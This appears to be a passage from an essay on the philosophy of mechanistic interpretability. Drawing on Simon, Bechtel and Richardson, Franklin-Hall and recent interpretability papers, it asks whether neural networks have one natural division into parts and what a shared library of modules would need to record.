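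Bechtel and Richardson, in *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, the opening of their book *Discovering Complexity*, retell Simon's story of two watchmakers. Each makes watches with 1,000 pieces. One joins ten pieces into a stable unit, ten of these into a larger unit, and ten larger units into a watch. The other's watch holds together only when all 1,000 pieces are in place. Customers keep interrupting, and each time the unfinished unit falls apart. If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for every piece added, the two watchmakers complete a unit and a whole watch, respectively, with probabilities of

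$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004.$$

Simon concluded that complex systems evolve much faster if they consist of stable subassemblies. He also pointed out that the forces holding matter together differ greatly in strength. The energies are about 140 million electron volts inside an atomic nucleus, 5 electron volts in the bonds that hold a molecule together, and 0.5 electron volts in the bonds that fold a large molecule into shape. An atom therefore survives as a unit inside a molecule.

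Neither argument transfers well to neural networks. Training adjusts all the weights together instead of joining finished units, and engineers can pause it without losing anything. A transformer also has no series of bonds of very different strengths. Each stage can connect to any later one through the residual stream, and nothing in the design makes neighbouring stages connect more strongly than distant ones.

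A network might still be nearly decomposable, but researchers would have to measure this. The philosopher William Wimsatt suggested comparing the strength of interactions within subsystems with the strength of those between them. Bechtel and Richardson read this ratio as an estimate of the error an investigator risks by studying the parts separately. Researchers could calculate it for a transformer using virtual weights, though these leave out the nonlinearities.

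Even in biology, Simon's argument covers only how systems arise, not what happens to them later. Richard Levins and Wimsatt objected that parts can specialise and adapt to one another once they are together. Mitochondria, for example, descend from free-living organisms, but nobody could now explain how they work without describing the cell around them. In a neural network, the parts adapt to one another from the first step of training.

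The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argued that an organism does many things, and that an investigator's view of what it is doing guides the search for parts. Someone who thinks of the heart as a pump will look for chambers and valves, while someone interested in its rhythm will look for the tissue that generates and conducts electrical signals. Similarly, in a network, negative name movers belong in an account of the whole behaviour but not in a list of helpful parts. Kauffman's argument leaves open whether there is one right division once investigators agree on what the system is doing.

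### Shortcuts that fail in predictable places

Bechtel and Richardson describe two strategies that scientists use before they know whether a system has natural parts, and they do not assume that it does. In decomposition, scientists assume that the system's activity results from a few simpler functions that interact very little. In localization, they assign each of these functions to a part. Both strategies are heuristics, shortcuts that make a large search manageable. Chess players, for example, need shortcuts because a game of 60 moves, with 30 choices at each, could go in roughly $10^{88}$ ways.

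An example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin shows how much simpler a description becomes if its parts are assumed to be independent. Suppose a population has $n$ genes, each with $a$ variants. If the genes are inherited independently, describing the population takes $n(a-1)$ numbers. If they are linked, it takes a number for every combination except one, or $a^n - 1$. For six genes with five variants each, that is 24 numbers if the genes are independent and 15,624 if they are linked. Similarly, ablating GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads one at a time takes 144 experiments, but ablating every possible set of heads would take about $2 \times 10^{43}$.

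A heuristic fails where its assumptions are false, so its failures are systematic. For example, sparse autoencoders are trained on the assumption that few latents are active at once, which leads to feature absorption when one feature occurs only alongside another. Investigators who know this assumption can tell where to distrust the results.

Bechtel and Richardson distinguish several kinds of failure, one of which is assigning the wrong function to a real part. They repeat the psychologist Richard Gregory's warning that if a radio hums after someone removes a resistor, that doesn't mean the resistor was there to suppress the hum. Anyone who labels an attention head by what the network loses without it can make the same mistake.

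A scientist can also propose the wrong set of functions. In 1842 the chemist Justus Liebig worked out a complete scheme of animal nutrition from the composition of food and waste. He had to guess what happened in between, and since food is chemically more complex than waste, he assumed that animals only break substances down. His scheme fitted his data, but Claude Bernard later showed that animals also make substances they need.

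The most serious failure occurs when the system has no separable parts of the kind the scientist is looking for. Bechtel and Richardson call a system a component system if each part's own make-up determines its behaviour, so that a scientist can study each part alone. In an integrated system, the organisation of the whole helps determine what each part does, often through feedback.

Transformers have some properties of component systems and some of integrated systems. Stages add their outputs to the residual stream, but what each one adds depends on what earlier stages have written. Within a single pass, later layers cannot feed back to earlier ones, which removes one common source of integration. Attention heads sometimes behave like components, as when Merullo and colleagues redirected the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium and the mover heads responded as expected. Neurons in superposition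 are closer to an integrated system, because what a later stage reads from one feature depends on which others are active.

Bechtel and Richardson think that we can learn only from experience how far a system can be decomposed, and that we often learn more from a failed decomposition than from a successful one. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are an example, because only ablation revealed that they were part of the division of labour.

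### Borrowing biologists' methods

Some philosophers now recommend the same strategies to researchers who study neural networks. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should investigate a sufficiently complex network as they would an organism. They object to explaining one output at a time, because this does not show how the system will behave in new circumstances. For instance, the image model CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label with the word "phone" on it. Researchers had not predicted this from ordinary reliability tests, but it was easy to explain after they found neurons that responded to both pictures and written words.

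Kästner and Crook's main example is a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, by Chris Olah and colleagues. They generated images that strongly activated each neuron and used these images to sort the neurons in the first five convolutional layers into families. They then traced the connections of the curve-detecting neurons back to the input. Early neurons respond to simple edges and stripes, later ones combine these into lines, and the last combine lines into curves. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but its algorithm takes a few sentences to describe.

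The neurons might instead have been detecting particular curved objects, so the researchers tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fills, and the neurons still responded. One researcher then wrote a curve detector by hand, setting its weights based on the description of the circuit, and it responded to test images much as the original neurons did.

Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, calls this last step recomposition and treats it as a third strategy alongside decomposition and localization. It is a demanding test because a description has to be quite specific before anyone can build from it. A builder could not set a single weight from the description "the middle layers process shapes." Success shows that the described mechanism can detect curves, and the similar responses are good evidence that InceptionV1 detects them in much the same way.

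The curve circuit, however, contains only about 1 per cent of InceptionV1's parameters, which Rabiza puts at between 5 and 6 million. He warns that large networks may resemble non-decomposable systems, in which each part's behaviour depends heavily on many others. For such networks, he suggests looking at explanations based on the overall pattern of connections. He does not measure how decomposable any network is.

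Kästner and Crook are more optimistic. They point out that researchers know every weight in a network and can perform any intervention they like, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. But researchers have not been able to work out from this which weights belong together. Kästner and Crook also expect findings to transfer from one model to another, because developers increasingly use the same architectures and because there may be few efficient ways to do a complex task, an argument they take from Cao and Yamins. The evidence for such transfer is stronger for some types of attention head than for individual dictionary entries, many of which change with the random seed.

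### Detecting a part in several ways

Researchers used several kinds of evidence for the curve detectors, and Kästner and Crook regard doing so as an important norm. The norm follows Wimsatt's proposal that we should believe in things we can detect by several independent means. If two instruments that work on different principles show the same structure in a cell, neither instrument is likely to have created it.

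This is one of Craver's four marks of a real part, as collected in Franklin-Hall's *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*. Scientists should be able to detect the part with several independent devices and to change something else by manipulating it. The part should also have a stable cluster of properties and exist in the system under ordinary conditions, not only in a contrived experiment.

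Franklin-Hall objects that no device identifies the parts of a mechanism for us. An electron micrograph shows how dense a cell is at each point, but the scientist has to decide where one component ends and the next begins. The objection also applies to the curve detectors. The generated images, the artificial curves and the weights all support the claim that these neurons detect curves. But the researchers chose neurons as their units before collecting most of this evidence, so it is much weaker evidence that a neuron is the right unit.

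Agreement between methods is more informative when they start from different lists of parts. The two accounts of the Dallas prompt, one based on transcoder latents and one on neurons, agree on some steps, which supports those steps but not either list of parts. Disagreement is also informative, as when Bushnaq and colleagues' analysis of weights attributed the previous-token head's job to several heads. Comparing two sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds is a weak test because both rely on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions.

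### Quarter-neurons

Franklin-Hall developed her objection with an example from neuroscience. When a neuron's dendrites are exposed to neurotransmitters, the neuron releases neurotransmitters at the far end of its axon. In the textbook explanation, the neurotransmitters bind to receptors, channels open, sodium rushes in, and more channels open in sequence along the cell until calcium enters the terminal and triggers the release.

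Franklin-Hall then describes another true explanation, which divides the neuron crosswise into four chunks. The neurotransmitter changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the fourth releases neurotransmitters. This account has organised parts and puts the causes in the right order, but no neuroscientist would accept it. She asks which rule about mechanisms excludes it.

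None of Craver's four marks of a real part rules out a quarter of a neuron. Ordinary instruments can measure its properties, interfering with it affects the next quarter, and it exists in healthy cells. It is also stable enough. A large chunk of a cell changes in some respect whenever anything inside it changes, but the only property that matters to the explanation is the chunk's ability to pass on the signal, and that lasts about as long as the neuron works at all. Requiring the most stable parts possible would not help, because it would favour atoms over proteins, which fall apart outside a narrow range of conditions.

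Craver's mutual manipulability test has the same weakness. Franklin-Hall makes the test more precise by splitting it into three questions. Does changing the part's input change the whole's output? Does changing how the part responds to its inputs change how the whole responds? Does the part's output change when the experimenter gives the whole system an input that produces the behaviour? The answer to all three is yes for a quarter-neuron.

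A similar case is easy to construct for networks. Suppose we divide GPT-2 small's 12 layers into four blocks of three. Ablating any block changes the model's answer to an indirect-object prompt, and changing the names in the prompt changes what that block writes to the residual stream. Every block therefore passes the test, but saying that block 1 affects block 2, and so on, doesn't explain how the network chooses a name.

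Mutual manipulability does exclude some parts. In the linear network with hidden units $h_1 = a + b$ and $h_2 = a - b$, the idle coordinate $v = b$ fails the test. But $h_1$, $h_2$ and the coordinate $u = a$ all pass, although they come from two different divisions of the same layer. The test can therefore identify an idle part within a division without determining which division is correct.

It also accepts a part that plays no role in the network's normal operation, such as the direction in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network that activates a dormant unit. Craver's requirement about ordinary conditions helps rule out this direction, because the route through the dormant unit operates only during the experiment. Franklin-Hall is right that this requirement cannot exclude quarter-neurons, but it is a useful safeguard when researchers search for directions automatically.

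Franklin-Hall considers two possible solutions. The first is that the right parts are those that scientists in the field accept. She calls this deflationary, because it reports which parts scientists use without explaining why those are better. In interpretability, it would justify treating attention heads as parts only on the grounds that researchers already do so. The second is that only explanations in terms of fundamental physics are fully adequate, which most philosophers of mechanism reject because biologists do not explain things that way. Franklin-Hall concludes that the mechanists' account of explanation is half finished, not that it is mistaken.

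One could also reply by considering more than one phenomenon at a time. Voltage-gated sodium channels also carry signals in heart and skeletal muscle, so a biologist who understands them in nerve cells can use them to help explain those tissues too. A quarter-neuron is much less useful elsewhere. The channels also explain why a poison that blocks them stops all four quarters from working, which would otherwise look like four separate failures. By this standard, a good part is one that investigators can reuse, and modular subassembly needs such parts.

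This reply helps against quarter-neurons, but recurrence alone would again favour parts that are too small. Atoms recur in more mechanisms than sodium channels do, and a single multiplication recurs in every computation a network performs. Such parts are little help in proposing a mechanism, because they would fit almost any proposal. A useful module must recur in several mechanisms but be absent from many others. How widely it should recur probably depends on which mechanisms the investigator wants to explain.

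### One true division or several useful ones

Interpretability researchers have recently taken up the same question. In a 2025 survey of open problems, Lee Sharkey and colleagues described the hope of "carving neural networks at their joints". The phrase comes from Plato, who compared good classification to a butcher cutting an animal at its joints. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reply that the metaphor assumes, without good reason, that a complex system has one natural division regardless of what we want to explain.

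Williams and colleagues draw their main argument from the life sciences, where mechanisms are described at different levels. A neuroscientist may treat the firing of a neuron as a single step in a larger mechanism, while someone else explains the firing itself in terms of ion channels. Both are describing mechanisms, and neither description is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues conclude that investigators should judge divisions of a network by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that one division may suit someone who wants to control outputs while another suits someone who wants to detect deception. Philosophers call this view explanatory pluralism.

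The argument from levels does not fully support its conclusion. Ion channels are parts of neurons, so the two descriptions are compatible, and there could still be one correct division at each level. The harder cases in networks are rival divisions of the same layer that do not nest inside one another, such as two dictionaries trained with different seeds, or neurons and the coordinates of the vector they write. Franklin-Hall adds that appealing to levels cannot settle which parts are genuine, because identifying the parts one level down requires already knowing which pieces count as parts.

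Results from networks give pluralism better support. In Li and Subramani's comparison, an investigator could reasonably prefer the heads and MLP blocks when looking for machinery common to many prompts, but the neurons when trying to disable a single ability. The division does not depend only on investigators' choices, however, since the number of live subcomponents in Bushnaq and colleagues' model hardly changed when they allowed for more.

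Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a position between the two sides. They think every network that has learned to generalise contains an "ur-explanation", the computations it actually performs on its learned representations, and they argue that this explanation is unique. They call an explanation faithful if it reproduces the network's activations at each layer as well as its outputs. But they hold that the best explanation for a person depends on the concepts that person has and the precision they need. Someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe needs more detail than someone who wants to steer its tone.

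This definition would exclude many false explanations, including algorithms that give the right answers but imply different intermediate activations from the network's. However, it can still allow several correct ways to divide the same computation into parts. In the linear network above, an account in terms of $h_1$ and $h_2$ implies exactly the same activations as one in terms of $u$ and $v$, so both are perfectly faithful.

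Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that every method of finding a network's parts depends on theory. A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder, for example, has already assumed that features are sparse and linear. The results are not arbitrary, because an assumption can turn out to be false of a particular network. But researchers who share an assumption may agree on a division only because they share it.

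### Can a division be wrong?

Pluralists can hold that the right division depends on a purpose without accepting every division, partly because a division comes with claims about what its parts do, and those claims can be false. For example, the resistor was never a hum suppressor, regardless of what the repairer wanted to know. The "islands and beaches" label on Dorrell's latent is just as wrong for computer code.

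A division can also be accurate but bad for its purpose. The four blocks of GPT-2 small are nearly useless for explaining how it chooses a name, because disabling one disrupts almost everything the model does. But engineers who spread a large model over several chips often divide it into blocks like these, since each chip can then pass its results to the next. Pluralism plausibly accounts for both judgements. On the view that a network has one true division, the engineers' blocks would be a convenience and not real parts, though it is hard to see what practical difference this would make.

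Pluralists risk letting someone choose a division's purpose after seeing the result. Makelov and colleagues' direction gives an experimenter some control over GPT-2 small, so its discoverer could say it was meant for control after it failed as an explanation. Williams and colleagues partly guard against this by asking for divisions that work across different research contexts. Researchers could do more by stating beforehand what a division is for and which result would count against it.

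In modular subassembly the purpose is already fixed, because an investigator wants parts that meet the four conditions on a module. Experiments could show whether neurons, heads or weight components meet these conditions best in a given model. They could also show that different divisions work equally well, or that one is better for copying and another for recalling facts.

### What a shared library would have to record

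If every network had one correct division, a library could list each module once, and laboratories could add entries without coordinating. If a network has several correct divisions, the library would have to record which one each module belongs to. One laboratory might list a previous-token head, and another might list the pair of weight subcomponents that draws attention to recent tokens in several heads. Both entries could be accurate, but an investigator who treated them as separate modules in the same hypothesis would count some of the same attention twice. Leask and colleagues did something similar when they added a latent to a dictionary that already represented its information.

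Researchers could avoid some of this by first listing roles, such as "attends to the previous token", and then recording which parts perform each role under each division. But investigators can use a role in an experiment only if they can find what performs it in the network, so the library would still need entries for those parts and a way to translate between them. Most published circuits would be hard to translate because they list only the most important parts.

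A successful library could also make its choice of parts look more natural than it is. If most entries were attention heads, investigators would search for heads, find some, and add them. This is Franklin-Hall's objection to treating parts as right only because scientists accept them. Simon, quoted by Bechtel and Richardson, admitted a similar risk. He wrote that if some important systems are complex without being hierarchical, we may largely fail to notice or understand them. A library could reduce the risk by including failures, such as behaviours that no combination of its modules explained and prompts on which a familiar module behaved differently than usual.
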